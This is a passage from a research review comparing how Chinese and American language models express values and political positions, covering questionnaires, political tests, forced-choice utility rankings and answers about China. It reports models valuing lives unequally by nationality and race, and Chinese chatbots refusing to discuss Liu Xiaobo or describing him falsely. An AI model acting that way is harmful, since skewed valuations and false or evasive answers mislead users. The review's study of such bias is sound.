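*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared questionnaire answers with responses to specific dilemmas in four American and six Chinese models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max. Each model answered the 40 Schwartz items and then 1,440 questions in which values conflict. GPT-4o scored how strongly the responses expressed each value. Its scores for the questionnaire responses correlated with the models' self-ratings at 0.87 on average. The self-ratings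 therefore seem not to be arbitrary, though this check relies on the judgement of another language model.

Prompt language can also change the results. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen in English and Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model. If a study prompts each model in its developer's main language, an effect of language can look like an effect of the developer's nationality.

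### Whether old questions hide the differences

In *AdAEM*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that many test questions are outdated, too generic or already in the models' training data, and so capture only the values all models share. For example, nearly every assistant will approve of caring for other people, so asking about it cannot distinguish between models. A model may also have learned the usual answer to a famous survey question without giving similar answers elsewhere.

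Duan and colleagues instead use a system that writes its own questions. It tests questions on models from different cultures and periods, then revises the questions to find recent or culturally controversial topics that best reveal how the models differ. They used it to generate 12,310 questions based on Schwartz's theory of values and then tested 16 models.

The objection that the questions are too bland to separate respondents is convincing for the Schwartz items on kindness and justice, but less so for the World Values Survey, which asks about homosexuality and abortion. People in different countries disagree strongly about both. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the models nevertheless rated homosexuality as highly justifiable in most settings. The Economist's results also show that the survey can reveal large differences between models. It is harder to rule out that the models are familiar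 with the questions, because the questionnaires and their results have been online for years.

The new method, AdAEM, has the opposite problem and can understate agreement. Suppose two models agree on 90 of 100 questions. A questionnaire of familiar questions might include only those 90 and show complete agreement, while a system that looks for differences might include only the other ten and show no agreement. AdAEM is useful for finding what models disagree about, and researchers could then check whether those disagreements follow national lines, but it cannot measure how much the models agree overall.

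For that, researchers would need to choose the questions without looking at the models' answers. The full set of Kialo statements comes closer to this than either approach, because Negru and colleagues first selected debates by the number of votes from the site's users, although they then used models to pick the statements relevant to Hofstede's dimensions. The models differed considerably on that set, but the most similar pairs each had one American and one Chinese model.

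## Placement on left-right political tests

Most Chinese and American models score left of centre on political tests, which convert a set of answers into a position such as left or right. The difference between the two countries' averages is much smaller than the differences among models from the same country.

Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), an influential early comparison, covered 24 models. They agreed more with Democrats than with Republicans on an American political quiz, and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they leaned the same way on a range of other tests. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, object that the quiz is a commercial product with an undisclosed scoring method and that nobody has validated it as a scientific instrument.

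### The Political Compass

Researchers most often use the Political Compass, an online questionnaire from 2001. It has 62 statements, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". According to *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), 14 of the statements are about the economy, 7 about countries and the world, 6 about sex, 5 about religion, and 30 about personal values and society.

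The result is a point on two axes that run from −10 to +10. The economic axis goes from left (collective control) to right (free markets), and the social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, calculate the two scores as

$$E = \frac{1}{8}\sum_q e_q + 0.38 \qquad S = \frac{1}{19.5}\sum_q s_q + 2.41$$

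where $e_q$ and $s_q$ are the points for the chosen answer to statement $q$. Eighteen statements count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither.

The website keeps its scoring rule secret, so researchers must infer it by submitting answers and recording the scores. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) did this with 372 random sets of answers. It also showed that a habit of answering can look like a political view. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, which looks clearly authoritarian. A model that answers at random scores in the centre on average.

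Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the test to five models four times each. These are the average scores in English, where lower numbers mean further left or more libertarian:

| Model | Developer's country | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | United States | −5.65 | −3.87 |
| GPT-4o | United States | −5.68 | −5.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | −5.71 | −6.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 | China | −6.28 | −6.03 |
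| Mistral Large | France | −4.87 | −5.35 |

GPT-5.2 is closer to Qwen (about 0.6 points away) than to GPT-3.5 (2.2 points away). The exact order means little, however, because it depends on the language of the test. Qwen had the most left-wing economic score in English, but in French only GPT-3.5 was further right. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed between 40 and 50 percent of the pairwise rankings.

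Debevc and colleagues compared four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, using 300 combinations of wording, language and answer order. They measured how often a model's preferred answer leaned towards the libertarian left, which would be 50 percent by chance. The largest Gemma model's answers leaned that way on 71 percent of economic statements and 70 percent of social ones, and the largest Qwen model's on 67 and 69 percent. The share rose with size in both families, from 50 percent for the smallest Gemma model and 55 percent for the smallest Qwen model.

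A model's size mattered more to its placement than its developer's country. Several explanations predict a trend with size, but part of the trend arises because small models answer less consistently. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre because its answers followed no detectable political direction, not because it held moderate positions.

*Large Means Left* (2025) also reports that larger models are further left, using a test that compares their answers with the positions of German parties. DeepSeek R1 had the median score of the models tested, and the American model S1 was 1.8 percentage points further from the centre. The paper concludes from this that cultural differences are unlikely to affect political bias, but the comparison is weak evidence because S1 is built on Qwen, a Chinese model.

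### Scaling models together with voters and politicians

The centre of the Political Compass is wherever its designers put it. Political scientists avoid this problem by placing people relative to one another, according to how they vote or answer surveys. In ideal-point scaling, each person $i$ has a position $\theta_i$ on a line, and the probability of a yes to proposal $j$ is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

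Here $b_j$ is the position at which yes and no are equally likely, and $a_j$ is how sharply the proposal divides people. If $a_j$ is 2 and $b_j$ is 0, someone at +1 votes yes 88 percent of the time and someone at −1 votes yes 12 percent of the time. A computer finds the positions that best fit all the votes at once. The pattern of who votes with whom determines which proposals are left-wing, so nobody has to decide that beforehand.

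Aldahoul and colleagues used this method and related ones to place 43 models among American politicians, judges and voters. They asked each model to choose an answer while pretending to be a member of Congress, a Supreme Court judge or a voter. They first posted the study in 2025 and have since added newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM 5 Turbo and Qwen 3.5 35B, though none from Moonshot.

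The models gave their positions on 1,221 congressional votes held since 2007. They were to the left of the typical Republican and spanned nearly the whole distance between the parties. GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B and GPT-5.4 were among the most conservative. On 1,749 Supreme Court cases, every model was to the left of moderate conservatives such as Chief Justice Roberts, and GLM 5 Turbo and Qwen 3.5 35B were again among those nearest the centre.

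The models were further left on 46 questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 Americans, and all of them were on the Democratic side. GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Google's Gemma 27B were more liberal than the average strong Democrat, while two Claude models and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE were the most conservative of the models. Aldahoul and colleagues' comparison with base models suggests that much of this lean comes from post-training.

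GLM 5 Turbo moved from one end of the range to the other when the questions changed. Its scores are also unreliable, because it gave usable answers to only 19 percent of the survey questions when the researchers reworded the instruction, and to none when they stopped telling it to pretend.

### Differences within and between countries

Aldahoul and colleagues also scored the models on each issue in the 2022 survey, using a scale on which the average strong Democrat is at 0 and the average strong Republican is at 1. The last column here is a simple average over all eight issues, including three the table omits.

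| | Guns | Immigration | Abortion | Police | Spending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| **Chinese models** | | | | | | |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 1.11 | −0.05 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.02 | 0.42 | 0.28 | −0.52 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| GLM 4 32B | −0.28 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.24 | 0.04 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 0.50 | 1.92 | 1.26 | −0.61 | −1.23 | −0.03 |
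| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.12 | −0.24 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.94 | −0.63 | −1.00 | 0.10 |
| **Some American models** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.34 | −0.52 | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −0.24 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.44 | −0.24 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.58 | −0.18 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
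| Grok 4 | 1.05 | 0.50 | −0.34 | −0.18 | −0.24 | 0.08 |

The six Chinese models average 0.03 and the 28 American models with issue scores average 0.05. This difference of about 0.02 is much smaller than the range within each country, which is 0.30 for the Chinese models and 0.56 for the American ones. Leaving out GLM 5 Turbo barely changes this.

Immigration comes closest to showing a national difference. On the 2022 survey, five of the six Chinese models score above 0.4 on immigration, compared with 10 of the 28 American ones. But that survey had only four immigration questions, and the difference looks much less consistent on the 2024 survey, where both DeepSeek models and Qwen 2.5 7B score −0.04.

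The results therefore count against the idea that a model's political positions follow its developer's country, at least on American issues. They also do not fit a simple version of convergent formation. On policing, DeepSeek V3.2 answered more conservatively than the average strong Republican, while DeepSeek V4 Flash answered more liberally than the average strong Democrat.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also found no significant difference between DeepSeek-R1's answers and those of a set of mostly Western models on 100 questions about sensitive American political topics. R1's answers did differ from the others on questions about China.

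### The Economist's questions for American voters

The Economist also gave models questions from a regular poll of American voters, and used a method adapted from the political scientist Lee Drutman to place them on an economic and a social axis. According to Why Evolution Is True, which quotes the July 2026 results, all the models were much closer to 2020 Biden voters than to Trump voters. xAI's Grok models were nearer the centre on economics but as liberal as the rest on social issues.

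DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model, and the only one that did not favour affirmative action for women and minorities. This could reflect Chinese values, but then other Chinese models should show the same pattern. Aldahoul and colleagues' scores suggest that V3.2's conservatism varies by issue. It has the most right-leaning average of their six Chinese models, mainly because of its score on policing, but it is still to the left of the median voter and of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its score on abortion is close to that of strong Democrats.

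When The Economist asked whether very rich people usually deserve their success, the answers did not divide by country. Grok mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek flatly disagreed, on the grounds that many of the very rich inherited their money. The four gave similar answers on same-sex marriage but were far apart on Taiwan's independence.

### What the axes leave out

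Most of these questions come from American or European disputes. A Chinese model has probably learned about American gun control mainly from American writing, so its answers may reproduce the arguments in that text. If so, Chinese and Western models would answer alike because they learned from the same text, and the tests would be poor at detecting Chinese values. The instruction to pretend to be an American voter could add to the effect, although most models gave largely the same answers when Aldahoul and colleagues removed it.

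A single position can also hide strong views that cancel out. Qwen 3.5 35B has an average of 0.10, which looks like a mild Democrat, but it scores 1.94 on abortion and −1.00 on government spending. Aldahoul and colleagues measure this kind of inconsistency by counting each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1 and taking the variance. If a share $p$ of the answers is conservative, the variance is

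$$4p(1-p)$$

The score is 0 when all the answers point the same way and 1 when they split evenly. The median voter scores 0.79, strong partisans average 0.61 and the models average 0.60. Qwen 2.5 7B, with 20 percent conservative answers, scores 0.63, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with 17 percent, scores 0.57.

The models' answers were much less consistent on Supreme Court cases. The median model scored 0.99, close to the maximum, on a similar measure of how evenly it sided with each party's judges. Many of these cases have no obvious liberal or conservative side in the text, so a central position on the court scale is weak evidence of a model's politics.

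"Left" and "right" mean something different in China. The Chinese left is associated with state ownership, nationalism and nostalgia for Mao, while people who want freer markets and constitutional democracy are usually on the right. In a 2018 study of answers to an online Chinese political survey, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu found that people who supported authoritarian rule also tended to support state control of the economy and traditional social values. American progressives, by contrast, combine left-wing economics with liberal social views.

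A model that expressed the views of the Chinese left should land in the authoritarian left of the Political Compass, but Qwen lands in the libertarian left, close to GPT. Even when Debevc and colleagues told models to answer as authoritarian left-wingers, an average of 74 percent of the economic answers were left-wing but only 48 percent of the social answers were authoritarian, slightly below chance. These averages exclude the smallest Gemma model. None of the four Qwen models did better than chance on the social statements.

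This is fairly good evidence that Qwen's answers do not follow the politics of the Chinese left, but weaker evidence about whether they follow the Communist Party's. Many of the social statements concern religion, sex and personal morality, so an atheist official who supports one-party rule could reject the religious statements and score as more libertarian than a devout American who supports democracy. The economic axis is also ambiguous, because two models can share a position on it for different reasons. DeepSeek's answer about inherited wealth, for example, could come from American progressive writing or from Chinese socialism.

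### When models can answer freely

All these tests make a model choose from a short list of options, which chatbot users rarely ask it to do. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* acknowledges that fixed options do not capture the full range of a model's political reasoning. Debevc and colleagues found that letting models write an answer before choosing an option systematically changed their position on the Political Compass.

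Aldahoul and colleagues tested free answers using 883 political questions that Americans had put to ChatGPT. They gave the same questions to five newer models, and three other models judged whether each answer was liberal, conservative or neutral:

| Model | Developer's country | Neutral answers | Liberal minus conservative, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 64% | 23.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | China | 76% | 18.0 |
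| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 80% | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 79% | 12.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | United States | 66% | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | United States | 81% | 6.3 |

Most free answers were neutral, so forced answers exaggerate how partisan the models are in ordinary use. The free answers still leaned liberal overall, and the Chinese models were again in the same range as the others. Grok's net lean was small because its many liberal and conservative answers largely offset each other. The three judges agreed only modestly, and all came from American or French companies, so their standard of neutrality may be Western.

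*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (Chen, 2025) scored free answers with a text classifier and got a different result on the social axis. It rated all six models, from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, as liberal but authoritarian. But the 300 prompts were about international politics, and a classifier may treat a description of a powerful state as support for one. DeepSeek's chat model also answered only 12.7 percent of the prompts. The result is better evidence that the choice of questions affects the scores than that these models favour authoritarian government.

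### Tests based on Chinese politics

The survey that Pan and Xu analysed would be a better starting point for a test of Chinese ideology, because it asks about disputes that divide people in China. No one appears to have published a comparison of Chinese and American models on it. The Political Compass is a poor substitute even when translated, and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* used 14 official language versions of it, none of them Chinese.

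The closest available evidence comes from *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), which examined how favourably models treat political figures. Among Chinese models prompted in Chinese, Alibaba's was more favourable to figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's to those associated with economic strategy and central planning. Among American models prompted in English, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were at opposite ends of the range. Because these comparisons are within each country, they show that Chinese models differ from one another on matters relevant to Chinese politics, but they do not measure how far Chinese models are from American ones.

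A Chinese political test could show whether the agreement extends beyond American issues. If both groups of models gave answers typical of Chinese liberals, their similarity would be harder to attribute to the American questions. Researchers would have to analyse questions about one-party rule separately, because Chinese developers train their models specifically for those.

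## Forced choices and the preference rankings built from them

On a questionnaire, a model can rate kindness, honesty and fairness all at 5 out of 5. In a forced choice, it must pick one of two options, and researchers can combine thousands of such choices into a ranking. These rankings are the best-known evidence that models' values become more alike as the models become more capable. But the original study tested only one Chinese developer's models, and some of the growing similarity may arise because weak models answer erratically.

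### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of possible events, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and including political events such as a national carbon tax in the United States. In each prompt, they give the model two of these descriptions and ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must answer with only "A" or "B".

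A model's answer can vary between attempts, so the researchers usually give it each prompt ten times. They also swap the two options, because some models tend to pick a particular letter. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that picking the same letter in both orders indicates indifference. Averaging over the two orders counts such answers as an even split.

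The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about, so the researchers start with random pairs. They then calculate provisional scores and ask mainly about pairs of outcomes that have similar scores and have appeared in few comparisons.

The scores come from a statistical model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the value of an outcome $x$ as varying from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is $\Phi(z)$, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, where

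$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$ Suppose that a fall in global poverty has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.16, and that receiving a horse has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.20. The difference between the means is 0.9. The variances add up to 0.36, whose square root is 0.6. Dividing 0.9 by 0.6 gives 1.5, and $\Phi(1.5)$ is 0.93, so the model should choose the fall in poverty about 93 times in 100. If both variances were nine times larger, the same difference in means would give only 69 times in 100.

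A computer finds the means and variances that best fit all the recorded choices, and the means are the model's "utilities". The utilities are only relative, because adding 10 to every mean would leave every probability unchanged. They can show that a model ranks a kayak above a horse, but not that it likes either.

A set of scores is useful only if the choices are consistent enough to fit on one scale. Mazeika and colleagues checked for cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1 percent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility score more than 60 percent of the time.

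### Similarity and capability

Mazeika and colleagues calculated utilities for 23 models, 18 with open weights and five without. They ordered the models by their scores on the MMLU test and measured the cosine similarity between each pair's lists of utilities. More capable models had more similar utilities. They also grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score, and the utilities varied less within the more capable groups.

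The models may agree largely because many of the choices are easy. Almost anyone would prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact, and a model that understands both descriptions should agree. But the models also clustered on 150 American policy proposals, which people disagree about. The method can detect such disagreement. When a language model answered as Bernie Sanders and then as Donald Trump, the two sets of utilities correlated at 0.13, compared with 0.98 for Sanders and his ally Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

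Mazeika and colleagues did not test their suggestion that overlapping pretraining data caused the convergence. All the models they list are post-trained chat models, so similar example answers or preference data could have had the same effect.

Another of their experiments gives some indirect support to the idea that the models learn their preferences from human text. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later, and compared two formulas for how much a delay of $t$ months reduces the value of money:

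$$\text{exponential: } e^{-kt} \qquad\qquad \text{hyperbolic: } \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

The exponential formula reduces the value by the same proportion with each extra month, while the hyperbolic formula reduces it by a larger proportion in the early months. People tend to follow the hyperbolic pattern, which can make them change their minds just because time passes. The more capable models' choices fitted the hyperbolic formula better and the exponential one worse. If capable models converged on preferences because they reasoned well, one might expect the exponential pattern, which avoids such reversals. Training on human text more easily explains the hyperbolic pattern, though some economists argue that this pattern can be sensible when the future is uncertain.

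### The Chinese models in the study

Mazeika and colleagues list 33 models they used for most of their experiments. Fourteen are Chinese, all versions of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 or Qwen 2.5. The other 19 come from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google and Ai2. The list includes no models from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, and the researchers do not report any results separately by the developer's country.

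All the Chinese models on this list are Qwen models, which makes it hard to look for a national difference by comparing the average similarity of American pairs, Chinese pairs and mixed pairs. Two Qwen models would probably resemble each other because Alibaba built both, so a high similarity between them would not be evidence of Chinese values.

Differences in capability would also complicate the comparison. Many of the smallest models on the list are Qwen models, including one with half a billion parameters, while all five closed models are American. A simple average could therefore make Chinese models look different from American ones just because more of them are weak. It would be fairer to test whether Qwen 2.5 72B's preferences are closer to those of Llama 3.3 70B, which is about the same size, than to those of a smaller Qwen model.

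Mazeika and colleagues report that similarity rises with capability across model families, which suggests that Qwen follows the general trend. This is evidence against Chinese models forming a group of their own, but it covers only one company and only the period up to 2024.

### How noise can look like convergence

Random errors make two sets of scores look less alike than they really are. Suppose each measured utility is the sum of a stable preference and some random noise. The noise in one model's scores is unrelated to the noise in another's, so it does not increase how much the two sets of scores vary together, but it does increase how much each set varies on its own. The measured correlation is therefore lower than the true one:

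$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

$R_A$ is the reliability of model A's scores, meaning the share of their variance that comes from stable preferences. One can estimate it by running the whole test twice and correlating the two sets of results. (The formula is for correlations, but a correlation is the same as a cosine similarity when each list averages zero.)

Suppose that every pair of models has a true correlation of 0.8, and only reliability differs:

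| Pair | Reliabilities | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.40 |
| One weak and one strong | 0.5 and 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Two strong models | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.76 |

A chart of these models in order of capability would show measured similarity rising steadily from 0.40 to 0.76, even though their underlying preferences were equally similar throughout.

The weak models were probably less reliable. Mazeika and colleagues found that they were less decisive and produced more cycles, and that utilities predicted their choices less accurately. A model that nearly always answers "A" will have almost equal utilities for everything, and the small remaining differences will be mostly chance. Noise also increases the variation between weak models, which could help explain why variation among models of similar capability falls as capability rises.

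The researchers tested whether utilities stayed stable when they translated the prompts, added typing errors, relabelled the options or inserted long stretches of computer code. The utilities correlated strongly across these changes. But the researchers ran these tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, not on the weakest models, where low reliability would matter most.

Researchers could correct for noise simply by measuring each model twice, estimating its reliability $R$, and dividing the measured correlation between models A and B by $\sqrt{R_A R_B}$. If the corrected similarity still rose with capability, noise could not fully explain the increase. The study does not report such a correction. Even this correction would miss consistent mistakes, such as a small model misunderstanding the same description in the same way every time.

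So noise probably accounts for part of the trend, but nobody can tell how much from the published results. This matters for convergent formation, the explanation that capable models arrive at similar values from different starting points. If weak models have few stable preferences, the trend would show preferences becoming stable, and the models might have agreed as soon as they had stable preferences.

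### Exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues also used utilities to calculate how a model trades one thing for another. They asked about different numbers of each item, such as 10 or 100 lives saved in a particular country, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

$N$ is the number of units of item $X$, $a_X$ describes how much the utility rises as the number grows, and $b_X$ is the utility of a single unit. The logarithm means that going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. The exchange rate is the number of units of one item that has the same utility as a given number of another. If two items have the same slope $a$, it is

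$$\frac{N_Y}{N_X} = e^{(b_X - b_Y)/a}$$

By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. If models favoured their developer's country, an American model should have ranked American lives above the others.

The formula can also turn a small preference for one country into an extreme exchange rate if the slope is low, meaning that the model's utilities depend little on how many people are saved. An exchange rate of ten to one requires a gap of 2.3 between the two countries' utilities when the slope is 1, but only 0.46 when it is 0.2. The researchers discarded items whose utilities fitted the curve badly, but a curve can fit well and still be nearly flat.

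### A replication with newer Chinese models

In October 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium (2025) published exchange rates for newer models, including three from China. The choices concerned people of different races, sexes, religions and immigration statuses. Arctotherium sorted the models into roughly four groups:

| Models | Developers' countries | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | United States | Large differences between people in every category |
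| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2, Kimi K2 | United States and China | Fairly equal, but lower values for white people, men, "illegal aliens" and US immigration agents |
| GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano | United States | Strong preferences that differ from GPT-5's, but also lower values for white people, men and immigration agents |
| Grok 4 Fast | United States | Nearly equal |

These groups do not divide the models by country. All three Chinese models share a group with models from OpenAI and Google, while OpenAI's models are split between two groups. On race, Arctotherium found DeepSeek V3.1 almost indistinguishable from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the grouping is one person's rough summary, and a formal measure of similarity might have grouped some models differently.

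DeepSeek V3.1 was the only model that valued people born in the United States above immigrants. It valued them 4.33 times as highly as skilled immigrants, while GPT-5 valued most immigrants two to three times as highly as the native-born. V3.1's preference is hard to see as a Chinese value, especially since the model also gave atheists a relatively low value even though China's ruling party is officially atheist.

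The agreement between DeepSeek and GPT-5 is more informative because the preference they share is odd. GPT-5 valued white people about a twentieth as much as others. Arctotherium doubts that any company intended this, and companies that train their models to treat people equally would not aim for it. Convergent formation also gives no obvious reason for capable models to arrive at such a ratio. Shared bias, from either common text or copied outputs, better explains an unintended preference that appears in both countries' models. Shared mistakes on multiple-choice tests are evidence of common origins for a similar reason.

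The wording of the questions suggests that the models' preferences come from their training text. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest among the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second lowest, although both terms usually refer to the same people. Its choices seem to have followed the words' connotations in English writing. The categories also come from American politics, so the Chinese models had probably learned about them largely from American text. Choices about migrant workers in Chinese cities, for example, might not produce the same groups.

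Grok 4 Fast is an exception to the shared pattern. Arctotherium suspects that xAI deliberately trained it to value people equally. If so, developers can remove the pattern when they try, and other models may share it partly because nobody corrected it.

### Giving the model a neutral option

A model that values all lives equally cannot express this directly when it must answer "A" or "B". Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether this forced choice produced the unequal values. They gave GPT-4o every pairing of the 11 countries from the exchange-rate experiment, in both orders and in three trials. One version of the question had a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and the other had a four-point scale without that option.

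With the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of countries, so all 11 received the same score. With the four-point scale, it again valued some countries' people above others. Khan and colleagues conclude that the unequal values came largely from the question format. They averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but this does not affect the contrast between their own two scales.

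The finding that models express indifference by always choosing the same letter partly answers this criticism. If GPT-4o picks "A" whichever country comes first, averaging its choices across the two orders gives the countries equal value, even without a neutral option. But this works only when the choice depends on the letter. If the model picks the same country in both orders when forced to choose, but picks "no preference" when that option is available, averaging the forced choices still records a preference.

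The two results are compatible if the forced choice works as a tiebreaker. A shopper with no real preference between two brands may still pick the same one every time. Similarly, GPT-4o may have a weak but consistent tendency to pick some countries, which has no effect once it can answer that all lives are equal. In that case, the tendency is real, but an exchange rate of ten to one exaggerates its strength. The neutral answer may also come from post-training, since companies train their models to treat people equally.

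Critics have also objected that the original prompt asks the model to compare two pieces of news. Learning that someone in a rich country nearly died of a rare illness could suggest that something has gone wrong there, so a model might rank this news lower without valuing the person less. When one critic reworded the prompt to make clear that exactly one of the two events would happen, GPT-4o's preferences between countries became much weaker. The study's lead author replied that the team had meant the model to compare states of the world, and that telling it the people would otherwise die changed the results little. The two rewordings differ, so both findings could be correct.

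The lead author has also said that exchange rates come much closer to one to one when models reason before they answer. This suggests that forced choices mostly capture a model's immediate response. They may be a poor guide to what the model would do after reasoning, which many current models do by default.

Khan and colleagues found that format also affects other choices. They had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, and asked five American and French models to judge 600 pairs. On three of the six cultural dimensions, comparing two letters directly gave significantly different results from rating each letter alone. Asking the models for reasons first also changed the results on three dimensions.

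These criticisms are most serious for exchange rates between groups of people, where a neutral answer is available and models have probably been trained to give it. They matter less for choices like a kayak or an asteroid. Neither the neutral-option test nor the letter experiment included a Chinese model, so DeepSeek or Qwen could still keep some of its preferences when offered a neutral answer. Comparing how often Chinese and American models choose "no preference" would be more useful than another table of exchange rates.

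### Ranking people, companies and countries

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, a website by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), uses forced choices to show how DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 rank prominent people, companies and countries. For countries, the researchers ask each model which of two it would rather see gain influence and which it trusts more to be a force for good. For people, they also ask whom the model would rather work for and whom it cares about more.

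The model compares every pair in both orders, once per order for each question, and gives a brief reason before it chooses. The researchers then calculate scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which is also the basis of chess ratings. It gives each country a strength $s$. The difference between two countries' strengths determines how often the model should choose one over the other, by the same formula that developers use to fit reward models to preference data. Unlike Thurstone's model, it has no separate variance for each item. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed wins most probable, and the Center for AI Safety converts them to the chess scale:

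$$\text{Elo} = 1500 + \frac{400\,s}{\ln 10}$$

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64 percent of comparisons, and a 400-point lead to winning 91 percent. The points measure how consistently a model chooses one country over another, not how strongly it prefers that country. A model that always prefers Canada to Brazil, but only slightly, could show a larger gap than a model whose answers vary but sometimes include very strong reasons.

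Phan and colleagues report "clear differences in who AIs favor, trust, and want to see succeed". Models could all favour the same countries, so these differences alone are not evidence against value convergence. Testing for convergence requires comparing the models' rankings with each other, which is possible because the dashboard's data files record the winner and the reasons for each pair.

The study includes only one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it can't separate the effect of country from the effect of developer. Even if country made no difference, DeepSeek's ranking would have a one-in-four chance of being the least like the other three. Adding Qwen, Kimi and GLM would show whether Chinese models share a ranking.

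China's position in the rankings is also a poor measure of a model's general values, because Chinese rules prohibit content that harms the nation's image. DeepSeek might rank China first because of late training on that subject and still agree with Claude about every other country. Researchers could test this by removing China, Taiwan and the United States from the lists and checking whether the remaining rankings match.

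Refusals could also distort the result. The researchers drop any comparison that a model refuses to make. If DeepSeek declined to compare China with the United States, its score for China would depend on easier comparisons with other countries, and the ranking would omit the choice on which the models were most likely to disagree. The researchers also turn off extended reasoning, so the rankings reflect quick answers. They don't let a model answer that it trusts two countries equally.

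## Answers to questions about China and other states

Chinese and American models disagree most clearly about China. Studies often report this disagreement as a single rate of "bias" or "censorship", which can combine refusals, false statements and different judgements. Only the different judgements are differences in elicited values.

### Refusal, falsehood and judgement

Liu Xiaobo was a writer and human rights campaigner who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which three leading Chinese chatbots all refused to give any information about his life. In another study, a Chinese model falsely described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A model that described his career accurately and then argued that the state was right to imprison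 him would instead be making a judgement.

Refusals and false answers are not good evidence of what a model favours. A refusal shows that the model avoids a subject, but not what it would otherwise have written. A false answer may come from censored training text, deliberate training or ordinary error.

In answers about Taiwan, falsehood can be hard to separate from judgement. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a verifiable fact that the People's Republic has never exercised jurisdiction over Taiwan, and an answer to the contrary would be wrong. But the claim that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China is a judgement about who is entitled to govern the island, which facts about who does govern it cannot settle.

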